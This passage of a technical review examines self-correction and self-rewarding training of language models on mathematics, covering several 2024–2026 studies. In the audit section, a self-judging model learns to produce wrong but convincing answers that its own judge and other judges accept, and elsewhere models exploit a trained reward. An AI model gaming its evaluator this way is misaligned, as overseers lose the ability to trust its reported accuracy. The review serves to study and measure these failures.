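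Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the gold label to decide when to stop. Because the model never revised a correct answer, self-correction could not lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the gold label. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, using the whole test set for GPT-3.5 and a random sample of 200 questions for the other models.

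| Model | First answer | One review | Two reviews | With gold labels to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Without gold labels, every model's final answers were less accurate than its first answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is closely related to the model that Yuan and colleagues trained, did worst by far.

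Part of the drop in accuracy came from the wording of the review prompt. Asking a model to find problems can evidently lead it to conclude that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama-2 only to verify its answer and explain, accuracy fell to 58.0% after one review instead of 43.5%, though it still dropped to 41.5% after the second. With this wording, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point, or one question out of 200.

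The study also compared debate with majority voting on GSM8K. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses per question, and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

These results are only indirect evidence about a self-judge, because revising an answer is a different task from scoring one. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop only has to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones, and it may be able to do that even when it cannot fix a mistake.

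### What later work found about self-checking

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports part of the original finding, in a more specific form. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models lean towards accepting wrong solutions when they check their own work or that of models from the same family. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models could still improve somewhat by checking themselves, contrary to what the title of Huang and colleagues' paper suggests, but stronger models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families could not. The study links this to the stronger models already checking their work while solving a problem, at rates of 73% to 96%, so a separate check has less to add.

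*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether this reflects a bias toward a model's own errors or general leniency. It gave six models only wrong answers to questions about medical images, and adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. The evidence is less clear for mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult open-ended mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own responses, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's responses rather than its own. All the judges caught the errors of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, more easily than those of the stronger models.

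The difficulty of the errors may therefore matter as much as who made them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-3.5 fixed their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. If this is right, self-checking will not necessarily get easier as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are hard to see.

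Training models specifically to check solutions can help, however. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after such training. Yuan and colleagues instead drew their judging examples from general conversations.

### How leniency affects the pairs

Self-rewarding compares responses from the same model, so the model's preference for its own work cancels out if it raises every response's score equally. The resulting pair is wrong only if the judge favours an incorrect response over a correct one.

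Suppose a judge simply accepts or rejects each solution. It accepts a correct solution with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, its false-positive rate. Given one solution of each kind, and assuming independent judgments, the probabilities are

$$
P(\text{right order}) = t(1-f), \qquad P(\text{wrong order}) = f(1-t),
$$

and otherwise the two solutions tie. With the invented values $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.6$, the judge puts 36% of such pairs in the right order and 6% in the wrong order, and the other 58% are ties. If the ties drop out, six in seven of the remaining pairs (86%) are correct, even though the judge accepts most wrong solutions. A lenient judge wastes a lot of problems, but the pairs it does produce can be good.

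The additive rubric removes this protection. When the judge rates two solutions as equally correct, the points for organisation and thoroughness still separate them. If those points are unrelated to correctness, they break ties correctly only half the time, and the share of pairs in the right order falls from 86% to 65%. Leniency and a rubric that rewards style therefore do more harm together than either would alone.

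### Separating the rubric from the judge's ability

This interaction also makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, since both predict scores that have little to do with correctness. The most useful evidence is a small test by Zhang and colleagues, who gave the scoring prompt to GPT-4o, which is much better at mathematics than Llama 2. Its scores for complex mathematics solutions agreed with human judgments only 32% of the time. When GPT-4o instead compared two candidates for a single step of a solution, agreement was 88%.

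A capable judge thus did poorly when scoring whole solutions, which suggests that the scoring method is at least part of the problem. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because a random choice between two steps would be right about half the time, whereas a random score from 0 to 5 would match far less often. A single step is also easier to check than a whole solution. In one of several later attempts to fix the self-judge, Zhang and colleagues trained with step comparisons, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH. But they had also prepared the model with different judging examples, so the rubric was not the only change.

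A cleaner test, which none of these experiments includes, would keep the model, the problems and the initial training fixed and replace only the five criteria with a question about whether the answer is correct. If accuracy then rose, the problem would be the rubric. If accuracy stayed flat but gold labels on the same problems raised it, the more likely cause would be that the model cannot recognise its own mistakes.

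## Changes to the self-judge meant to make it work on mathematics

Four projects from 2024 and 2025 tried to make the self-judge more reliable. Two trained on mathematics problems and reported gains on them. In one of these, the model compares single steps of a solution, and in the other it estimates the probability that its reasoning is correct. The remaining two projects used general prompts, and neither showed a clear gain in mathematics. One trained the model to judge better, and the other discarded pairs on which two of the model's internal signals disagreed.

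### Comparing steps instead of whole solutions

GPT-4o had agreed with people far more often when it compared two steps than when it scored a whole solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their method, Process-based Self-Rewarding, on pairs of steps. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares each candidate with the other five. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins:

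$$
\text{Score}(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}(\text{the model judges } s_i \text{ better than } s_j).
$$

The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The model adds the chosen step to its solution and repeats the process until the solution is complete. If all six candidates have the same score, the search drops the previous step, along with its preference pair, and tries again from there.

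DPO then treats the problem and all earlier steps as the prompt, so the loss affects only the two competing steps. When DPO compares whole solutions, it also lowers the probability of any correct steps in the rejected solution. However, the search never checks the final answer. If an early step is wrong, all six candidates for the next step may build on the mistake, and the model still trains on the one it rates highest.

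Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B. They used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to split 28,889 written solutions into numbered steps for the models to imitate. For the judging examples, they trained a separate model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual steps as right or wrong. That model picked the best and worst candidate steps in a tree search, and o1 compared the same steps and explained its verdict. They kept about 4,700 comparisons in which o1 agreed with the step model and gave the same verdict whichever step came first. The later self-rewarding rounds used no gold labels, but the judge had already learned from human labels and a stronger model.

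Nearly all of the judge's improvement came from this preparation. On 500 held-out comparisons, the small model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 92.8% during preparation and was 92.2% after three rounds of self-rewarding. The large model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 95.6% and was still 95.6% after the three rounds. These comparisons are probably easier than those in the search, because each one pairs a best step with a worst step and two other models had already agreed on which was better.

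The table shows greedy accuracy in percent. M0 is the base model, M1 is the model after preparation, and M2 to M4 are the models after the self-rewarding rounds. The average also includes Gaokao 2023, a set of Chinese entrance-exam problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, M0 | 70.1 | 51.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 36.1 |
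| 7B, M1 | 88.5 | 69.5 | 36.0 | 6.7 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| 7B, M2 | 88.8 | 69.7 | 36.3 | 16.7 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| 7B, M3 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 39.9 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| 7B, M4 | 88.8 | 73.3 | 38.7 | 13.3 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| 72B, M0 | 87.5 | 69.7 | 28.9 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 48.6 |
| 72B, M1 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 41.8 | 13.3 | 45.0 | 55.9 |
| 72B, M2 | 92.6 | 76.4 | 41.8 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| 72B, M3 | 93.7 | 76.4 | 42.7 | 23.3 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
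| 72B, M4 | 93.7 | 76.6 | 44.1 | 23.3 | 57.5 | 60.6 |

The clearest gain from self-rewarding is the small model's 3.8-point improvement on MATH. On the full test set of 5,000 problems, that would be about 190 more correct answers, too many to be explained by chance. The large model's one-point gain on MATH could be due to chance.

Average scores rose by 4.4 points for the small model and 4.7 for the large one, while the whole-solution baseline rose by 1.2 for the small model and fell by 1.3 for the large one. The average gives every test equal weight, though AIME has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, so a few answers on these tests can change it noticeably. For the large model, three more correct answers on AIME and five more on AMC account for about four fifths of the gain.

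The step method also had more data to learn from. The small M1 writes about nine steps per MATH problem, and each step can produce a pair, while the baseline gets at most one pair per problem. Some of the step method's advantage may come from the number of pairs rather than their quality.

Training changed how the models wrote. The large model's solutions to MATH problems fell from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, but the steps became nearly 60% longer on average, so total length barely changed. Zhang and colleagues link the shift to fewer, longer steps partly to the judge's preferences, which suggests that a step judge can favour length too.

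The judge can also pick steps at test time. With six candidates per step, the large M1 scored 79.1% on MATH, higher than M4 without a search. M4 with the same search scored 79.3%. The judge's comparisons evidently contained useful information, but DPO transferred only part of it to the answers the model gives without a search.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) may reduce the need for human step labels. It trains a step judge without them, using a language model's own next-token probabilities. This judge was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than a prompted judge at finding the first wrong step in a solution. It was also more robust as a reward for further training than a judge trained on correct labels, which models quickly learned to exploit.

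### Training the judge along with the model

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to improve the judge inside the training loop. Their model writes seven responses to each prompt and judges each response eleven times with the original five-point rubric. It then acts as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own written judgments and deciding which applies the rubric more accurately.

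For each prompt, the method selects the response whose eleven scores vary most. The meta-judge compares that response's judgments two at a time, in both orders, and the method corrects for any bias toward the first or second position. It then fits an Elo-style rating $\varepsilon$ to each judgment, so that judgment $m$ beats judgment $n$ with probability $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair. DPO trains on these pairs together with ordinary pairs of responses.

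Wu and colleagues also changed how they selected response pairs, to stop responses from growing longer. The chosen response was the shortest one with a score near the top, and the rejected response was the longest one with a score near the bottom. In the last round, if the scores for a prompt ranged from 1 to 5, any response scoring at least 3.4 counted as near the top. This is reasonable for chat, but on a mathematics problem, a difference of 1.6 points could be the only sign in the judge's scores that the shorter solution is wrong.

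The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for four rounds of 5,000 general prompts, with judge training in the first two. As in the original loop, the model first trained on judging examples from human rankings. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%.

Wu and colleagues' only separate result for mathematics is from the mathematics category of AlpacaEval 2. The model improved only slightly in that category, although it improved clearly in most of the 18 categories. GPT-4 compared whole responses, so the result does not measure how many answers were correct. They did not test the model on GSM8K or MATH.

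The judge itself improved less than one might infer from the win rate. In the preprint *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu and colleagues had each model pick the best and worst of seven responses and checked whether GPT-4 agreed with the order. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed 72.3% of the time after two rounds with the meta-judge and 60.0% without it. After four rounds the advantage had almost disappeared, with agreement at 79.3% with the meta-judge and 78.4% without it. On responses that people had ranked, the final judge agreed with the human order 63.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the seed model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge improved little on responses it had not written.

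The meta-judge also developed a strong bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time at first and 97.7% one round later. The judge therefore learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones.

Mathematics poses a further difficulty because the meta-judge checks whether a judgment follows the rubric, and none of the rubric's five criteria is correctness. A judgment that misses an arithmetic error can win if it applies those criteria well. The meta-judge is also the same model as the judge, so it may well miss the same error.

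### Keeping pairs on which two internal rewards agree

A model trained with DPO has a second way to score responses. The derivation of DPO implies a reward of $\beta \log \rho(y)$ for each response, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The more training raised a response's probability, the higher its implied reward, regardless of what the model writes when prompted to judge it.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B and checked which response in each pair the prompted judge and the implied reward ranked higher. The two signals disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as if each had picked at random.

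Their remedy starts with two unlabelled responses. The implied reward gives a probability $P$ that the first response is better:

$$
P = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_1) - \beta \log \rho(y_2)\big).
$$

The prompted judge gives a second probability, $Q$, which is the model's probability of naming the first response when asked to choose. Zhou and colleagues average $Q$ over two prompt wordings and both orders of the responses. DPO trains on a pair only if $P$ and $Q$ favour the same response, which it treats as chosen. A second loss applies to every pair on which $P$ or $Q$ is more than 70% confident in either response, and it pulls the other probability towards the confident one. The labels can change as the model trains.

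Agreement helps if the two signals make different mistakes. Suppose they are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right with probability

$$
\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}.
$$

If two signals are each 60% accurate and their errors are independent, they are right on 69% of the pairs on which they agree. Independence is doubtful here because the implied reward comes from training on the judge's earlier labels, so it can inherit the judge's errors. The second loss also makes the signals agree whether or not they are right.

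On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, the filter kept the pairs on which both signals agreed, and their labels were more accurate than those either signal gave alone. In ordinary self-rewarding, the prompted judge was right only about 50% of the time with Mistral-7B and 60% with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Over three rounds, the method raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. GSM8K accuracy did not improve, going from 36.6% to 36.5% for Mistral-7B (two fewer correct answers) and from 49.2% to 48.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct (four fewer).

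This is weak evidence of how the filter would do on mathematics problems, because all the training prompts came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Zhou and colleagues attribute the flat scores to these prompts and to a low learning rate. An external reward model did no better on the same prompts, and GSM8K accuracy in that run fell from 37.2% to 35.1%. The method used no gold labels for mathematics, but it needed human preference data for the 2,000 examples used to train the model to judge.

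### Confidence in the reasoning

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, replaced the written verdict with a probability. Their method, CORE-PO, shows the model a problem and one of its own solutions and asks whether the reasoning is correct, with "True" and "False" as the options. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True". A second question asks in the same way whether the final answer is correct, given the reasoning. For a problem $x$, reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, the total score is

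$$
C(r, a \mid x) = C(r \mid x)\; C(a \mid x, r).
$$

If the model is 90% confident in the reasoning and 80% confident in the answer, the solution scores 0.72. Ties, which are common with the five-point rubric, are rare with such scores. The prompt also includes four other solutions the model sampled for the same problem, with a warning that they may be wrong. The score may therefore partly reflect how many of the samples agree, as a vote does.

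The model writes five solutions to each problem, and DPO trains it to prefer those with higher scores. The preference pairs come from the current model throughout training, while the reference model stays fixed. The training problems come from GSM8K, MATH, the ARC-Challenge science questions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

Jang and colleagues compared CORE-PO with a self-judge that scores general quality and with their own version of Prasad and colleagues' voting method. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, in percent. The MATH column covers only Level 5, the hardest problems.

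| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH Level 5 | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 84.2 | 22.6 | 84.5 | 32.4 |
| with quality scores | 85.2 | 19.8 | 86.2 | 34.3 |
| with voting | 85.7 | 25.1 | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| with CORE-PO | 86.8 | 24.6 | 87.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 90.0 | 45.4 | 89.1 | 30.6 |
| with quality scores | 90.9 | 48.1 | 90.2 | 32.6 |
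| with voting | 91.0 | 49.6 | 91.0 | 34.3 |
| with CORE-PO | 91.3 | 49.6 | 92.2 | 37.5 |

CORE-PO improved both models on all four tests, but on mathematics it was about as good as voting. The largest difference there, 1.1 points on GSM8K with Llama, is about 15 questions, and each result comes from a single training run. Its advantage over voting was more consistent on the science questions. This fits its purpose, since a model can easily choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question through bad reasoning.

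Jang and colleagues used gold labels to select the final models. They saved a copy of each model every 200 steps and kept the one with the highest accuracy on ARC-Challenge validation questions, which may have helped the ARC results in particular. The GPQA result has a different weakness because the test used the extended set, which includes the main set used for training. The models had therefore already trained on most of the test questions, though without seeing the answers.

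Checking each statement separately seemed to help with mathematics. When the score averaged the model's confidence in each statement of the reasoning, Llama reached 88.5% on GSM8K and 25.3% on MATH Level 5. The GSM8K result was the best of any training method tried with Llama, and it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that single steps are easier to judge.

CORE-PO also helped on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle that was not in its training data. The player must combine four numbers to make 24. Llama's greedy accuracy rose from 7.2% to 18.8% with CORE-PO, but only to 8.3% with voting.

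One experiment, on ARC-Challenge only, compared CORE-PO with training on gold answers. Llama reached 87.4% accuracy with gold answers and 87.5% with CORE-PO. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the reasoning correct in 79.2% of the untrained model's solutions, 73.6% after training on gold answers and 81.5% after CORE-PO. The model trained on gold answers had started to discuss every option, and it often made mistakes about the wrong ones while still choosing the right one. Using gold answers and reasoning confidence together gave the best result, with 88.3% of answers and 81.9% of reasoning correct.

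*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found a similar match with gold labels on mathematics, using GRPO instead of preference pairs. The reward came from a judge that did not see reference answers and was calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. After 100 training steps, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with gold answers and 72.8% with random rewards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the judge and the gold answers runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points, so training with the judge could still be slightly worse. An ordinary judge reached 75.5%, 1.3 points below the calibrated one, but this difference could be due to chance.

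### What the convergence theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for iterative self-rewarding. Their model does not write a verdict or answer a question about its reasoning. The reward of a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current model:

$$
r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).
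$$

The effect of this reward follows from the derivation of DPO. The best possible new model multiplies the old probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so with this reward

$$
\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.
$$

Each round therefore makes the most probable response more probable. Suppose that a problem has three possible responses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $\beta = 1$, one exact update changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. The order never changes, so if the most probable response is wrong, each round makes that wrong response more probable.

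The theorems concern how quickly this happens when the model learns from a limited number of samples. Fu and colleagues use $\kappa_0$ to measure how spread out the starting model's probability is across responses. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the most probable response. If that probability is 1% for every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100. In some hard cases, any algorithm that runs a single round with $n$ samples leaves the top response at or below 50% on at least roughly a $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$ fraction of prompts. The 50% threshold matters because greedy decoding always finds a response with a probability above 50% but can miss a less probable one.

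The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response $y_T^*$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$
\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.
$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples per round. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability of the top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are above zero, that $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that the class of models contains the ideal solution to the training objective. The term $B_T$, which depends on the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while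 $A$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model and that this is why self-rewarding works.

The theorem supports that conclusion less well than it appears to. Fu and colleagues' definition of $c$ also covers the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. This means $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, even when $T = 1$, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. A very poor starting model would make $c$ small and $A$ large, and more rounds do not reduce $A$.

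Long solutions make $c$ very small. If each token of a 200-token solution has a probability of 95%, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.0035%. With that $c$ and 10,000 samples, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is about 1.7. Ignoring the unknown constants, the theorem then guarantees only that a share of prompts is below 170%, which is true of any model. A small $\gamma$ weakens the bound further, and $\gamma$ can be small because two solutions that differ by one word can have nearly equal probabilities. Fu and colleagues also prove a version for linear softmax models, which are much simpler than the transformers behind current language models, and leave the extension to transformers as an open problem.

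The guarantee does not apply to any of the judge prompts in the four projects. A written score, a comparison of steps or a probability of "True" can rank a less probable solution above a more probable one. A judge could therefore correct the model when its most probable solution is wrong, but a bad judge could also make the model worse. The theory rules out both outcomes by using the model's own ranking as the reward.

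The theorem also doesn't address whether answers are correct. Concentrating on the top response raises accuracy only if that response is right more often than an ordinary sample. The probability of a full solution also differs from a vote share, which adds up all the solutions that reach the same answer. In the original self-consistency experiments, weighting votes by this raw probability gave much worse results than counting votes equally, so raw log-probability may be a much weaker guide to correctness than a vote count.

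## An audit of a self-judging model on grade-school mathematics

A self-judging model may learn to write wrong answers that its judge accepts, a failure that its test accuracy does not reveal. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested for this on GSM8K. Zhou kept the gold labels out of both training and judging and used them only to check the judge's verdicts afterwards, a procedure the paper calls a hidden-anchor audit.

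The main experiments used Qwen3-4B as both solver and judge. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without access to the correct answer, and accepted those scoring at least 0.5. Each question with both accepted and rejected answers supplied one preference pair, with an accepted answer as the chosen response. An iteration therefore produced at most 128 pairs, far fewer than IRPO used. The model was then trained on these pairs with DPO. Zhou ran two iterations and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

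Unlike Yuan and colleagues' five-point rubric, the judging prompt included correctness as an explicit criterion. The judge scored the final answer and the reasoning separately, and only the answer score counted towards acceptance. The lack of a correctness criterion therefore can't explain what happened.

The solver, Qwen3-4B, gets about 93% of these problems right when it has room to work them out, which would leave few wrong answers to study. For the main runs, Zhou therefore lowered its accuracy to about 21% by turning off its thinking mode and allowing only a short structured reply with a final answer and a brief trace. The main results describe a model working far below its ability, and they don't show how Qwen3 would behave in normal use.

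### Acceptance rose and accuracy did not

On the full test set of 1,319 questions, training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge was already unreliable before training, when acceptance exceeded accuracy by 51 points, and training widened the gap to 74 points. In a longer run of five iterations, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

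Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training could have made the judge more lenient, the answers more convincing, or both. To separate these effects, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score the trained model's answers. On a subset of 128 test questions, this judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had changed. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average than those accepted before, which suggests that the judge was not simply rewarding length. They were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

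The judge's acceptance rates before training help explain why accuracy stayed flat. The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. If these rates held equally for every question, about 70% of the pairs would contain two wrong answers, 27% would prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and 2% would do the reverse. This is a rough estimate, since some questions are harder than others, but it suggests that most pairs taught the model to prefer whichever wrong answer the judge favored.

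Zhou also ran a control that replaced the judge's verdicts with exact matches to gold answers and kept the rest of the training the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. In the matching run with the judge's labels, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy did not rise. The inflated acceptance therefore came from the judge's labels, not from DPO. The set-up is a good test of whether training corrupts the judge's verdicts, but it can't show much about how much accuracy self-judging can add, because even perfect labels taught the model little.

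### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $p$ the share of its answers that the judge accepts. As before, $t$ is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and $f$ is its false-positive rate. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so

$$
p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.
$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy:

$$
p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a.
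$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals the share of wrong answers. It can therefore reach 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

In this form, the bound is simple arithmetic because acceptance can never exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The informative part is how close the gap comes to its ceiling, which the table shows for four of Zhou's settings. The ceiling is calculated from accuracy before training. TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that often mislead people.

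| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

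With normal reasoning, accuracy before training ranged from 76% to 88% across Zhou's tests, and the gaps were only 8.6 to 12.5 points. The bound explains much of this difference, since the model made few mistakes for the judge to accept. Even so, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers in the third row. A judge with a small gap can therefore still produce poor labels on the problems where the model needs to improve.

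Problem difficulty matters only through its effect on accuracy. On the two hardest levels of MATH, Qwen3-4B solved 63.7% of problems with normal reasoning, and the gap before training was 8.6 points. Low accuracy does not guarantee a large gap. Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers strictly, accepting only 13% of the wrong ones at the start, and training inflated its verdicts less than Qwen's.

### A second model family and panels of judges

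The result only partly carried over to another model family. Zhou repeated the full loop with Gemma-3-12B and five random seeds. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, neither changed significantly. The three inflated runs also produced longer answers, whereas Qwen's answers had become shorter. In those three runs, 40% to 44% of answers reached the length limit, compared with 14% before training. Self-judging in this regime can evidently corrupt the labels, but doesn't always.

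Adding more judges did not fix the problem. A panel can reject a wrong answer if just one member notices the error, but Zhou's judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families tended to accept the same wrong answers. Three judges that each accepted 60% of wrong answers independently would unanimously accept only 22%. Zhou's judges unanimously accepted 44% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, although only the Qwen judge had influenced the training.

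Training the model to satisfy all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted from 41% to 73%. Wrong answers also fooled a larger Qwen judge more often, even though it had played no part in the training. Zhou's explanation is that all of these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so each is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible.

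### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's remedy requires the judge to write down its own answer to the problem before giving a verdict, and to accept the model's answer only if the two match. The paper calls this committing first. The model's answer can stay visible to the judge throughout.

Telling the judge to recompute the problem and to reject the answer when uncertain did not work, as Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, which on a subset of 128 questions is probably a single wrong answer. A version that hid the model's answer completely gave almost the same result on the full test set, accepting 1.0% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones after training.

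The false-positive rate is low because a judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which is about 7% here. The observed rate is lower than that because two independent mistakes usually lead to different numbers.

The 71.9% rate is far above this ceiling, so the recomputing judge cannot have been solving the problems independently. Zhou concludes that the displayed answer anchored the judge, shifting its own result towards what it had just read. The judge may also have skipped the calculation. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens and returned only scores with a short explanation, whereas the independent solver in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 tokens and could reason first. Some of the improvement may come from the extra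 tokens for reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues had seen signs of anchoring in 2023. When they told GPT-4 to solve a mathematics problem before grading an answer to it, GPT-4 often repeated the answer's exact mistake. The reference solution that most improved its grading was one it had written itself in a separate conversation, which was then included in the grading prompt. The test therefore needed no gold labels.

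Zhou then used the version with the hidden answer to label training pairs. Over two iterations and three seeds, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the test subset, but accuracy stayed flat. The result was similar with Gemma, where Qwen3-4B supplied the independent answers. The verdicts matched the gold labels almost perfectly in all three seeds, but accuracy started at 24% and ended between 21% and 26%.

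Zhou takes this to mean that a reward signal does not create new ability. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion better, that clean labels are useful but can't make up for a training run too small to change much. Training on exact matches added only 3 points in the same set-up, which had very few pairs and a solver that could barely show its working. IRPO, with gold labels and far more data, gained much more from a single iteration.

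### A vote with one extra sample

A judge that commits first no longer evaluates the response in any real sense. It produces another answer to the problem and checks for agreement, which is what voting does. Suppose the judge solves the problem $m$ times and reaches the final answers $b_1, \dots, b_m$. A response ending in answer $a$ could then receive the score

$$
s(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(b_i = a).
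$$

With $m = 1$, this is Zhou's remedy. With larger $m$, the score is the vote share of $a$ among the judge's samples, and choosing the response with the highest score is self-consistency. If the judge and solver are the same model under the same conditions, committing to an answer first amounts to adding one sample to the vote.

A single sample gives a noisier label than a majority. In the earlier example, five of eight solutions ended in 12 and two in 15. If the model's next answer follows those proportions, a judge that relies on one sampled answer will choose 12 about 63% of the time, while a vote over many samples would almost always choose it. The single sample is therefore less accurate than the vote if 12 is correct, but more accurate if 15 is correct, because it picks 15 a quarter of the time.

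In Zhou's experiments, though, the judge could reason at length and the solver could not, so the judge was right 93% of the time and the solver about 20%. The labels were therefore closer to those of a much stronger model. In an ordinary training loop, the solver could reason as well as the judge, and the judge would lose this advantage.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, apply the same idea to judges in general. They assume that a judge without a reference answer or any other outside standard in effect solves the problem and checks for agreement. Suppose it is right with probability $c$, the problem has $k$ possible answers, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. Then

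$$
t = c, \qquad f = \frac{1-c}{k-1},
$$

and the judge favours correct answers only if $c > 1/k$, which means that it must do better than guessing. Open-ended numerical problems have many possible answers, so chance matches are rare. But if the judge and the solver tend to make the same mistake, $f$ is higher than the formula predicts. That is a particular concern when they are the same model.

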